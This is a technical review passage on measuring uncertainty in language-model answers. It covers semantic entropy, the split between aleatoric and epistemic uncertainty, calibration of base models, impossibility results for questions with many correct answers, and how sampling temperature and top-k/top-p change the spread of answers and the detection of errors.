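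On TriviaQA, semantic energy detected errors better than semantic entropy for both models tested. The AUROC rose from 0.696 to 0.748 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.751 to 0.810 for ERNIE-21B-A3B. In some datasets, nearly half of the answers on which all of a model's samples agreed were wrong. Semantic entropy is always zero for these unanimous answers, so its AUROC is 0.5, while semantic energy reached between 0.59 and 0.67 depending on the model and dataset. The logits therefore contain some information about confident errors, but not much. That information may also be unreliable, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits.

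### The argument from the Bayesian decomposition

Ma and colleagues say that semantic entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty, the opposite of what the ignorance view would suggest. Their label goes back to a formula for models whose parameters, the numbers that training sets, are themselves uncertain:

H[y|x] = E[H[y|x,θ]] + I(y;θ|x)

Here x is the question, y is the answer and θ is the parameters. E averages over all the parameter settings that are plausible given the training data. The same formula applied to the gambler's two coins, with the coin in place of θ. The mutual information I measures how much the answer would reveal about the parameters. According to Bickford Smith and colleagues in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Gal and colleagues explicitly named the average entropy "aleatoric" and the mutual information "epistemic" in 2017.

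When all the samples come from one finished model, θ is fixed. There is nothing left to learn about the parameters, so the mutual information is zero and all the entropy falls in the term labeled aleatoric. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) explains the label by reasoning that fixing a hypothesis "essentially" removes the epistemic uncertainty.

Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, apply a version of this to language models. They start from one given model with parameters w and compare it with other plausible parameters w̃:

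total = H(p_w) + average of KL(p_w ‖ p_w̃)

They call the entropy aleatoric and the average divergence epistemic. When p_w is the distribution over groups of replies with the same meaning, the aleatoric term equals semantic entropy. The epistemic term is very hard to estimate for a model with billions of parameters, so they measure only the entropy.

Others give the same kind of quantity the opposite name. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as inherent randomness in a model's output that is desirable because it keeps the model creative, and associates epistemic uncertainty with factual errors. According to the paper, ordinary entropy over tokens doesn't distinguish the two. It proposes an entropy that accounts for meaning, to isolate the epistemic kind.

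Both groups can use the same number because they are asking different questions about it. The ten replies that split five, three and two between Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne have a semantic entropy of 1.03 nats under either name. Once the model's parameters are fixed, chance affects only which reply is sampled. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) likewise describes aleatoric uncertainty for a given model as uncertainty about which class one will draw from its predictions. Those who hold the ignorance view want to know why the model spread its probability over three cities. The difference in names changes little in practice, since Aichberger and colleagues also use semantic entropy to detect likely hallucinations.

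The name is misleading if readers take this "aleatoric" uncertainty for chance in the world. The formula that Aichberger and colleagues use contains the model's entropy, whereas the cross-entropy identity for the marbles contained the bag's. For the model that gave red a probability of 0.9, the formula gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.325 nats, although the bag's entropy is 0.611 nats.

### Fixed parameters and ignorant models

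Fixing the parameters is different from knowing that they are right. A gambler who learns which way the bent coin is bent has removed some ignorance, and the remaining 0.325 nats of entropy are due to chance. If the gambler just assumes that the coin is fair, that also fixes a hypothesis, but it gives an entropy of 0.693 nats, more than double the true figure.

The same can happen with two equally weighted language models that represent the plausible parameter settings. The table shows, in nats, how the decomposition would classify the variation in their answers about the capital of Australia.

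| The two models' answers | Total | "Aleatoric" | "Epistemic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always Canberra, the other always Sydney | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both split evenly between Canberra and Sydney | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Both always Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true aleatoric uncertainty is zero in every row, yet the calculated value is 0.693 nats when both models split their probability evenly between the two cities. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) has the same problem. It defines aleatoric uncertainty as variability that no further training could remove, but uses the term for the entropy for given parameters. In this example, further training could easily remove that entropy by teaching both models to answer Canberra.

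*What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) demonstrates the problem in an experiment with a classifier, where the researchers control the randomness of the labels. At one point, the three possible labels are almost equally likely. At another, far from any training data, the label is completely determined, but the model has no evidence about it and assigns nearly equal probabilities. The true aleatoric uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.994 at the first point and 0 at the second. The model's entropy is at its maximum, about 0.99, at both.

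*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that the aleatoric term is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value, but only the learner's current best guess. In the examples above, the entropy is too low for the marbles and too high for the capital. Bickford Smith and colleagues similarly treat the term as an estimate of the entropy that would remain after unlimited further data. They point to earlier experiments with little training data in which assuming zero remaining entropy would have been more accurate.

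Averaging over several real models helps only when the models disagree. In the programming example from *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, pooling Qwen3-8B's three equally mistaken programs with other models' programs revealed a disagreement. Ignorance that all the models share stays in the aleatoric term or, as when both models always answer Sydney, doesn't appear at all. Most of the ignorance seems to be shared. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared three training runs of the 9.7-billion-parameter model, each with a different random seed. Disagreement between the runs accounted for only about 14% of the loss above the text's estimated entropy, and for even less if that entropy is lower than they assumed.

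What researchers hold fixed can reverse which variation they call aleatoric and which they call epistemic. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two decompositions that both contain an average of conditional entropies. Researchers who condition on the parameters call this average aleatoric. Those who condition on clarifications of the question call it epistemic, because they attribute any variation that remains once the question is clear to the model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues recommend varying the parameters to find uncertainty about the model and varying the clarifications to find ambiguity. Suppose a model's answers to "Who won the championship in 2024?" vary between sports and also between teams within each sport. With the parameters fixed, all of that variation counts as aleatoric. Under the other decomposition, the variation between teams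 that remains after the user names the sport counts as epistemic, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

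## The view that variation mixes the two

On the mixture view, a model's answers vary partly because it lacks knowledge and partly because some questions have more than one good answer, and the answers alone don't show how much of the variation comes from each. The main support for this view comes from two papers published in November 2025. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found that the sampled answers of base models are calibrated on several kinds of question, so the variation in those answers helps predict how often the models are right. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues proved that when a question can have several right answers, no calculation on the answer distribution can separate the model's uncertainty from the world's.

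### Why base models' samples match their accuracy

Nakkiran and colleagues measure a model's confidence by the share of its samples that give its most common answer. A model is calibrated if this confidence matches how often that answer is right. Nobody trains base models to make confidence match accuracy, and their output never includes a confidence estimate that anyone could correct.

Calibration appears anyway, on this account, because a systematic mismatch would be an easy way to lower the training loss. Suppose that whenever a model puts 70% on its leading answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple rule would improve its predictions: in all such cases, cut the leading answer to 60% and raise the others in proportion. When the leading answer is right, the rule raises the loss by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154 nats. When another answer is right, it lowers the loss by ln(0.4/0.3),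 or 0.288 nats. The average saving is

0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154 = 0.023 nats per question

and a training process that keeps pushing the loss down should find it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the link is exact. A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no rule of this type, which adjusts the leading answer according to its current share, can lower the loss.

The rest of the argument is less secure. It assumes that training finds every correction that is easy for the model to learn, for which there are only partial proofs. It also depends on these corrections being easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Edinburgh" less likely as its final answer, it may have to change the probability of the first word. It can do that only if it can already predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed, though it doesn't have to identify the right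 one. That seems plausible for the capital of France, but much less so for a long maths problem, where the model can't predict its answer until it has done the working.

The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly but may not be when they reason step by step. It doesn't predict calibration for models post-trained with preferences or rewards, since those methods don't minimise the same loss.

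### The experiments on calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five examples and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, for the maths problems, step-by-step reasoning. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the most common answer was right. They ran over 650 evaluations in total.

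Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. So a small model that gets most trivia questions wrong also spreads its answers more widely, by about as much as its lower accuracy warrants. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

Base models were calibrated on both sets of maths problems when they had to answer immediately, but step-by-step reasoning made them underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of the samples gave it. If 55 of 100 lines of reasoning reach the right number and the other 45 go wrong in different ways, the model's confidence is 55%, although a vote among its samples would nearly always be right. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident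 on the harder problems.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, what answers the model would give. The models were calibrated where the add-on could learn this easily and poorly calibrated where it could not, which was mostly in the cases with step-by-step reasoning. These results support the theory in a test that could have contradicted it, though they cover only 15 combinations of model and answer style from one model family.

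The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, where many people repeat the wrong answer. It also concerns only the share of the leading answer. If a model gives Canberra 70%, it can be calibrated in this sense even if it divides the other 30% badly between Sydney and Melbourne. Full calibration would need a separate correction for every possible distribution over the answers, which is far too many for a model to learn.

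A sensible-looking spread of phrases may still need correcting before it can be treated as a set of probabilities. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) used simulations in which he knew the exact probability of each underlying state given the evidence. He could recover these values from the probabilities that models assigned to phrases, but only after a separate calibration step. In his illustration, a model puts 60% on phrases that mean a patient needs urgent review, while the calibrated probability that the case is urgent is 51%. The order of the evidence in the prompt still affected the results.

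### Why calibration does not separate the two kinds

Suppose a model answers three sets of 100 questions. Each question has two possible answers, and the model always gives one a probability of 70% and the other 30%. In the first set, it predicts draws from a bag with seven red marbles and three blue ones. In the second, it answers factual questions that it partly knows, and the answer it considers more likely is right on 70 of them. The third set contains 50 questions of each type, with the same success rate on both. The table shows average uncertainties in nats.

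| Set of questions | Leading answer right | Model's entropy | Aleatoric, H(p*) | Epistemic, KL(p*‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble draws | 70% | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| Half-known facts | 70% | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
| Half of each | 70% | 0.611 | 0.305 | 0.305 |

The model is calibrated on all three sets, with the same entropy and the same average loss. More training could remove all the uncertainty about the facts and none of the uncertainty about the marbles, but neither the samples nor the accuracy figures show which set a question came from. Calibration means that the model's answers vary by the right amount given how often its most frequent answer will be wrong, whether because of chance, ignorance or both.

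### What variation shows when there is one right answer

Tomov and colleagues start from the same identity as the table, with H(p*) as aleatoric uncertainty and KL(p*‖p) as epistemic uncertainty (EU below). They then ask when the entropy of the model's distribution p tracks this divergence. We can estimate the entropy from samples, but we can't calculate the divergence without knowing p*.

If a question has one right answer, p* has zero entropy and the divergence simplifies to

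EU = −ln p(right answer)

so a model that gives the right answer half the time has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.693 nats.

High entropy now forces high epistemic uncertainty. A model that spreads its probability widely can't have much on any single answer, and so can't have much on the right one. If α is the largest probability that any answer can have when the entropy is at least δ, then

EU ≥ −ln α

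The model that split its answers about Australia's capital five, three and two had an entropy of 1.03 nats. With three possible answers and at least that much entropy, no answer can have a probability above 0.51, so the epistemic uncertainty must be at least 0.67 nats, whichever city is the capital. Its actual value is 0.69 nats, because the model answers Canberra half the time.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee because a model can be confidently wrong. If the entropy is at most 0.325 nats, the leading answer has a probability of at least 0.9. The samples look the same whether that answer is right or wrong, but the epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.105 nats if it is right and at least 2.30 nats if it is wrong, since the right answer then has a probability of at most 0.1.

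The model's average loss does limit how common confident errors can be, because each one is so costly. Suppose the average loss over all questions is 0.2 nats. Errors that cost at least 2.30 nats each can then make up at most 0.2/2.30, or 8.7%, of the questions. If the model is this confident on 80% of the questions, at most 10.9% of its confident answers are wrong. In general, for an average loss L,

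Pr(EU ≤ −ln γ | H(p) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L / [−ln(1 − γ) × Pr(H(p) ≤ δ)]

where δ is the entropy threshold (up to ln 2) and γ is the smallest probability that the leading answer can have at or below it.

This guarantee is weak when the model's average loss is high. If the average loss is 1 nat and the model answers half the questions confidently, the formula guarantees only that at least 13% of the confident answers are right. It therefore helps little on very hard questions, such as the graduate-level science questions on which Ding found that nearly half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong. Tomov and colleagues consider the bound tight in practice because training makes models confident, but a tight bound also requires a small average loss.

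Similar reasoning applies to disagreement between several models. The mutual information that measures their disagreement cannot exceed the entropy of their pooled prediction. If a question has one right answer, strong disagreement therefore implies that the pooled prediction has high entropy, and so high epistemic uncertainty.

These results explain why semantic entropy and related measures do well on trivia. They also show how much that success depends on the choice of questions.

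### Why no score can separate them in general

When a question may have several right answers, p* can be any distribution, and the guarantees no longer hold. Tomov and colleagues prove that nothing calculated from the model's answer distribution can replace them. In the proof, they take any distribution p over K answers and consider two possible truths.

1. The true distribution is p itself. Then KL(p*‖p) = 0, and the model has no epistemic uncertainty.
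2. The truth is always the answer that the model rates least likely, whose probability is p_min. Then KL(p*‖p) = −ln p_min. The smallest of K probabilities is at most 1/K, so this is at least ln K.

Entropy, the number of different answers, and the share of the most common answer all depend only on p. Any such score has the same value in both cases, although the epistemic uncertainty is zero in one and at least ln K in the other. So no such score can measure epistemic uncertainty reliably, and drawing more samples doesn't help, as with the two coins.

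For example, suppose a model is asked to name one princess in the film *Frozen* and answers Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33%. The model has no epistemic uncertainty if those are the true proportions, but it would have 1.11 nats of it if Anna were the only right answer.

The proof covers the worst case. A well-trained model will seldom face a question whose only right answer is the one it rates lowest, so a score might still do fairly well on average over the questions people ask. The proof also doesn't rule out methods that use other information, such as the wording of the question, the model's internal activations, or its answers to related prompts. One proposal is to train models on pairs of answers to the same question.

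Even rough knowledge of p* can make entropy useful again, though low entropy sometimes then indicates error. Suppose a user knows that a question is about a fair coin. A model that answers heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.325 nats, but its divergence from the true distribution is 0.511 nats. A model that answers heads half the time has the maximum entropy, 0.693 nats, and no divergence. Tomov and colleagues conclude that aleatoric uncertainty is a problem because its amount is usually unknown, not because it exists.

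Disagreement between models fails in the same way. Suppose one model always names Elsa, another always names Anna, and the true proportions are equal. The models disagree as much as they can with two answers, yet their pooled prediction is exactly right. Their disagreement reflects the fact that each model has the proportions badly wrong, but it wrongly suggests that the pooled prediction is wrong too.

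### Estimating true distributions from Wikipedia

To find out how much this matters in practice, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several right answers and a known p* for each. They started from two existing datasets. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) contains 2,042 questions, each with a definite list of right answers, such as the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. AmbigQA consists of Google queries that people annotated with every plausible answer. Tomov and colleagues reworded the questions to ask for a single answer, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

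The researchers estimated the true distribution by counting how often English Wikipedia states each answer. They divided Wikipedia into about 65 million short passages and searched for those that contained both a keyword from the question and one of the right answers. They then used a language model to check whether each passage stated the fact, because names like "Steve Jobs" and "Apple" often occur together in passages that do not mention who founded the company. An answer's probability was its share of the passages that passed this check. The researchers discarded questions with a count of zero for any answer, which left 468 from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

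For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives an entropy of 1.1 nats, close to the maximum for three answers. For the princesses in *Frozen*, the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives an entropy of 0.63 nats. The average entropy was 1.11 nats on MAQA and 0.64 nats on AmbigQA.

The researchers then drew 30 answers to each question from three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B), in both base and post-trained versions. They grouped the answers by meaning and calculated the divergence from the Wikipedia distribution. They measured success by concordance, the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the higher divergence. Concordance has the same scale as AUROC.

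### How the scores did

The table shows the range of concordance across the models for three types of score. TriviaQA, which has one right answer per question, is the comparison. The probes are small classifiers or regressions that use a model's internal activations to predict the divergence.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
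| Disagreement among the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Probes | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |

All three do well on TriviaQA and poorly on the other datasets. Their scores rank the questions gradually worse as the entropy of the Wikipedia distribution rises, and where it is highest, semantic entropy and disagreement tend to rank them in reverse. This matches the coin example. Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because base models did little better on MAQA (0.52 to 0.59) than post-trained ones (0.53 to 0.55).

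The proof does not apply to the probes, because they use the model's activations and not only its answers. Tomov and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the probes capture nothing beyond the answer distribution. That may be slightly too strong, since the probes outperformed semantic entropy on MAQA for every model, by 0.02 to 0.07. The activations may hold some extra information, or the probes may only have learned from their training examples which kinds of question tend to have a high divergence.

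Model size made a large difference. The table shows the concordance of semantic entropy for four Gemma 3 base models.

| Parameters | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

A small model often hasn't learned any of the right answers, so when its answers vary widely, the usual reason is missing knowledge. A large model has more often learned several of them, and more of its variation comes from sampling among them. On this reading, the mixture changes as models improve. Variation becomes a better sign of missing knowledge on questions with one right answer and a worse sign on questions with many.

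Tomov and colleagues' description, "near-random", fits MAQA better than AmbigQA. When they simplified the task to separating questions with a divergence above ln 2 from the rest, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.75 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma on AmbigQA, against 0.56 on MAQA. They attribute the higher score to the many AmbigQA questions for which nearly all the Wikipedia passages state the same answer. Although these questions have several correct answers, they are similar to questions with only one.

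TriviaQA has the opposite flaw as a comparison, because some of its questions seem to allow more than one answer. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) had a language model label TriviaQA's questions, and it marked about 16% as underspecified. A set with only single-answer questions might therefore show an even larger gap.

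### Whether counts of Elsa and Anna are a true distribution

Elsa and Anna are both princesses in *Frozen*, so no chance process decides between them. The counts, 188 passages about Elsa and 91 about Anna, show that people write more about Elsa, and they are affected by the same reporting bias that makes late trains more prominent than punctual ones. It is hard to see why a model should name Elsa exactly 67% of the time, which is her share of those passages, or what information it would lack if it named her every time.

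This affects what the benchmark counts as ignorance. The table compares four hypothetical models with the Wikipedia proportions. A right answer that never appears among a model's samples gets a probability of 1%, following Tomov and colleagues.

| Model's answers | Wrong answers | Entropy (nats) | Divergence from Wikipedia (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa 67%, Anna 33% | 0% | 0.63 | 0 |
| Elsa 33%, Anna 67% | 0% | 0.63 | 0.24 |
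| Elsa 50%, Anna 30%, Cinderella 20% | 20% | 1.03 | 0.23 |
| Always Elsa | 0% | 0 | 0.89 |

The model that always says Elsa is never wrong, but the benchmark assigns it by far the most epistemic uncertainty. It assigns much less to the model that says Cinderella a fifth of the time. A user who wanted a warning about wrong answers would prefer the ranking by entropy, which the benchmark counts as a mistake. Some of the low concordance may therefore come from scoring against a target that few users care about.

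Tomov and colleagues defend the counts with a version of the training-loss argument. They argue that an ideal model with unlimited data would match its training text, so the true distribution has to come from that text too. They cite earlier work in which models' answer probabilities on factual questions correlated with how often the facts occur in the training data, and they find that their own models perform better on facts with higher counts. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these proportions as the data grow. The argument makes sense if epistemic uncertainty means a mismatch with the training text, but it doesn't show that the counts give probabilities in the world. In their opening example, which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, the number of passages that mention metformin doesn't give the probability that metformin is the right drug for a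 patient.

Their robustness checks address a different worry, that counts from Wikipedia might be unrepresentative. They repeated the counting on RedPajama, an open imitation of Llama's training text, and on the Pile, another training corpus. The distributions were mostly very similar, and so were the scores. For Gemma 3 12B, the concordance of semantic entropy on MAQA was 0.55 with Wikipedia, 0.55 with RedPajama and 0.53 with the Pile, and on AmbigQA it was 0.66, 0.65 and 0.60. But they counted mentions in all three corpora, so the agreement can't show that mentions are the right thing to count.

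Tomov and colleagues also allowed for error in the counts, which average only 56 passages per answer on AmbigQA and 115 on MAQA. They averaged over the range of proportions that the counts make plausible. With the widest range, the concordance of semantic entropy fell from 0.55 to 0.50 on MAQA and from 0.66 to 0.56 on AmbigQA. They see this as support for their conclusion. It also shows that the results depend on how much one trusts the counts, especially on AmbigQA.

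The objection weakens the evidence about how badly the scores do in ordinary use, but it doesn't affect the proof, which holds for any true distribution, wherever it comes from.

### Tests that count wrong answers instead

Other researchers do not need a true distribution, because they test whether variation predicts wrong answers and accept any of the right ones. Yang and colleagues did this on the original MAQA and reached a much more favourable conclusion. They sampled five responses per question and measured how often the responses agreed. Averaged over five models, agreement predicted errors on factual questions with an AUROC of 0.81 when there was one right answer and 0.79 when there were several.

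However, they asked the models to list all the right answers. A complete list of the judges is a single right answer, so a model that can name them all should give much the same answer each time. When Yang and colleagues looked at the probabilities of individual answers, they found that the top answer's probability fell as the number of right answers grew, while the total for the top five stayed about the same. An uncertainty score based on the entropy of these token probabilities also lost more accuracy, with its AUROC falling from 0.75 to 0.68.

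*Why Don't You Know?* has a comparison closer to ordinary use, because it asks for one answer and changes only how many are right. It uses 539 questions, each written in matched versions. One version might ask for a particular faction in the English Civil War, and the other for either faction. All 16 methods did worse on average when there were several right answers. Semantic entropy's prediction rejection ratio, for which 0 is random and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.589 to 0.429. Asking the model for its confidence did worst, falling from 0.611 to 0.262.

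So variation still predicts errors when several answers are right, but less well. It may still work partly because a model that knows none of the right answers usually varies even more than one that chooses among several. With two of the five models, though, some methods did slightly better when there were several right answers. A smaller test with the reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found the same general decline.

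These figures fit the mixture view better than the near-random scores on the Wikipedia benchmark do. Adding right answers would make no difference if variation reflected only the model's ignorance, and variation would not predict errors at all if it reflected only the range of right answers.

Ambiguous questions don't always produce varied answers. *Why Don't You Know?* also included versions of its questions with an essential detail removed, along the lines of "When was that building constructed?" The models almost never asked for the missing detail. They tended to settle on one interpretation and repeat it, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for questions they got wrong. For these questions, variation reflected little of the world's uncertainty, and a user who relied on it would have had no warning that the question was unclear.

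Staliūnaitė and colleagues found a similar weakness with more natural questions. On AmbigQA, the semantic entropy of Llama 3.1 8B's answers distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of only 0.54. A classifier that used the model's internal activations reached 0.73, so the activations contained more information about ambiguity than the variation in the answers did. They also found that error rates rose steeply with semantic entropy on clear questions but only slightly on ambiguous ones. Giving an error detector information about which questions were ambiguous improved its predictions, in some cases by more than 0.1 on the prediction rejection ratio.

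Some methods estimate how ambiguous a question is by rewording it and measuring how much the model's answers change. Nahum and colleagues object that these answers also depend on what the model knows, a problem they call epistemic leakage. For example, if a model has never learned who won any championship in 2024, its guesses may vary even after the user names the sport.

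## The view that decoding settings and training set the variation

How much a model's answers vary also depends on its engineers, who choose the post-training that shapes the model's probabilities and the decoding procedure that turns those probabilities into text. On the fourth view, these choices determine much of the variation that a user sees, so it measures neither the world's uncertainty nor the model's. Ou and colleagues point out that changing the decoding procedure can change the spread of answers even if the question, the parameters and the token probabilities stay the same.

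### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Temperature, T, divides every logit before the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_T(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and then dividing by the sum. Suppose a model is about to name the capital of Australia in a single token, with probabilities of 0.7 for Canberra, 0.2 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, which gives 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.54, gives the first row of the table.

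| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.02 |

The model's knowledge of Australia is the same in every row, but the entropy nearly triples from the first row to the last. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), the entropy falls to zero as the temperature approaches 0, because the leading token takes all the probability, and every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely as the temperature rises without limit.

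Two other common settings remove tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, either a top-k of 2 or a top-p of 0.8 removes Melbourne, which leaves Canberra with 0.78, Sydney with 0.22 and an entropy of 0.53 nats. Melbourne would then never appear in the samples, although the model gave it a 10% chance.

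### From tokens to whole answers

The table describes a one-token answer. Most answers are longer, and temperature acts on each token separately, so it doesn't sharpen or flatten the distribution over whole answers in the same simple way.

Suppose a model must name the capital of Vanuatu, which is Port Vila. It starts with "Port" 60% of the time and then continues with "Vila" or "Moresby" equally often. The other 40% of the time it answers "Honiara", which we treat as one token. The table compares the usual way of applying a temperature of 0.5 with squaring the probabilities of whole answers and rescaling them.

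| Answer | Temperature 1 | 0.5 on each token | 0.5 on whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honiara | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.471 |
| Port Vila | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.265 |
| Port Moresby | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.265 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.089 | 1.097 | 1.058 |

Honiara is the most likely answer at temperature 1 but the least likely when each token is sampled at temperature 0.5. The first token is "Port" with probability 0.6 and Honiara's with probability 0.4, so lowering the temperature makes "Port" more likely. The probability of "Port" splits evenly between two answers at any temperature, giving each 0.3 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 therefore makes the three answers more nearly equal in probability, which slightly increases their entropy.

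Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two procedures differ in general, and call the belief that they are equivalent a common misconception. A shorter proof in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows where the difference comes from. Applying temperature to each token gives a reply y the probability

p(y | x)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …)

where each Z is the sum that rescales one token's probabilities. Rescaling whole replies would divide all of them by the same number, but the product of the Zs depends on which tokens came before. It is 0.52 for Honiara and 0.26 for the two answers that start with "Port".

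Differences in wording cause a similar problem. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital answers "Sydney" 40% of the time at temperature 1 and Canberra 60% of the time, with the Canberra replies split equally between those that start with "Canberra", "It's" and "The". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The squares are 0.16 for Sydney and 0.04 for each of the three Canberra wordings, so Sydney rises to 57% and Canberra falls to 43%. The wrong answer becomes the most common because the right answer's probability was split among three wordings.

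### How temperature affects the detection of errors

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the answers, so a change in temperature affects error detection only if it changes the order of the questions' entropies. It can change that order. Suppose a model divides its answers to one question evenly between two options, and its answers to another 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 among three. At temperature 1 the second question has the higher entropy, 0.82 nats against 0.69. At temperature 0.5 its entropy drops to 0.35 nats, while the first question's stays at 0.69.

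Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, measured how much the sampling temperature matters. They tested four open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on four sets of questions covering general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, drawing five answers per question at temperatures from 0.1 to 1. No single temperature was best for every model and question set. For Falcon-40B, semantic entropy detected errors best at 0.6 on TriviaQA but at 0.3 on arithmetic word problems. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, the best temperature on TriviaQA was 1.

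Their remedy is to draw each of the five answers at a different temperature (0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1) and then calculate the uncertainty score as usual. The method's name suggests chance, but drawing five temperatures without replacement from a list of five gives every question the same set. Cecere and colleagues compared this mixture with three alternatives:

- the temperature with the best result on the test questions themselves, which nobody could know in advance;
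- the temperature that worked best on average for other models and datasets;
- a fixed temperature chosen at random.

On average, the mixture's AUROC was 3.8% below that of the best temperature. The gap was 5.3% for the temperature that had worked best on other models and datasets, and 5.9% for the random one. The gaps were sometimes much larger. When Falcon-40B did arithmetic, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 at the best temperature and 0.78 with the mixture, but only 0.65 at the temperature that had worked best elsewhere.

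Cecere and colleagues report "statistical parity" between the mixture and the best temperature, meaning only that they found no statistically significant difference. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, semantic entropy fell from 0.82 to 0.75. The mixture also did worse than a random temperature in 10 of 12 tests of P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true. Even where the mixture works well, its entropy describes a blend of five distributions, so it is useful for ranking answers but doesn't measure the uncertainty in any one distribution.

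Another approach is to fit the temperature to data. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) did this for three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using about 60,000 questions with known answers from each of three datasets. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 at the fitted temperature and at most 0.83 at the fixed temperatures common in earlier work (0.5 and 1). On SQuAD, where a passage contains the answer, the AUROC was 0.78 at the fitted temperature and at most 0.67 at the fixed ones.

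Fitting also improved calibration on harder questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the average gap between the leading answer's share of the samples and its accuracy was 0.06 after fitting, compared with at least 0.16 at the fixed settings. On SQuAD, however, fitting slightly worsened all three models' calibration by this measure.

Temperature also affects how many confident errors researchers find. *HACK* (2025), which sorts models' false answers by how certain the model was, found more "certain" false answers when it sampled Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors at 0.5, so they would probably have found fewer at 1.

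These results support the fourth view's claim about the amount of variation. An entropy of 0.8 nats means little without the decoding settings. But the settings are usually the same for every question, so they can't explain why a model's answers vary more on one question than on another. That difference comes from the model's probabilities, and it predicts errors to some extent at every commonly used temperature.

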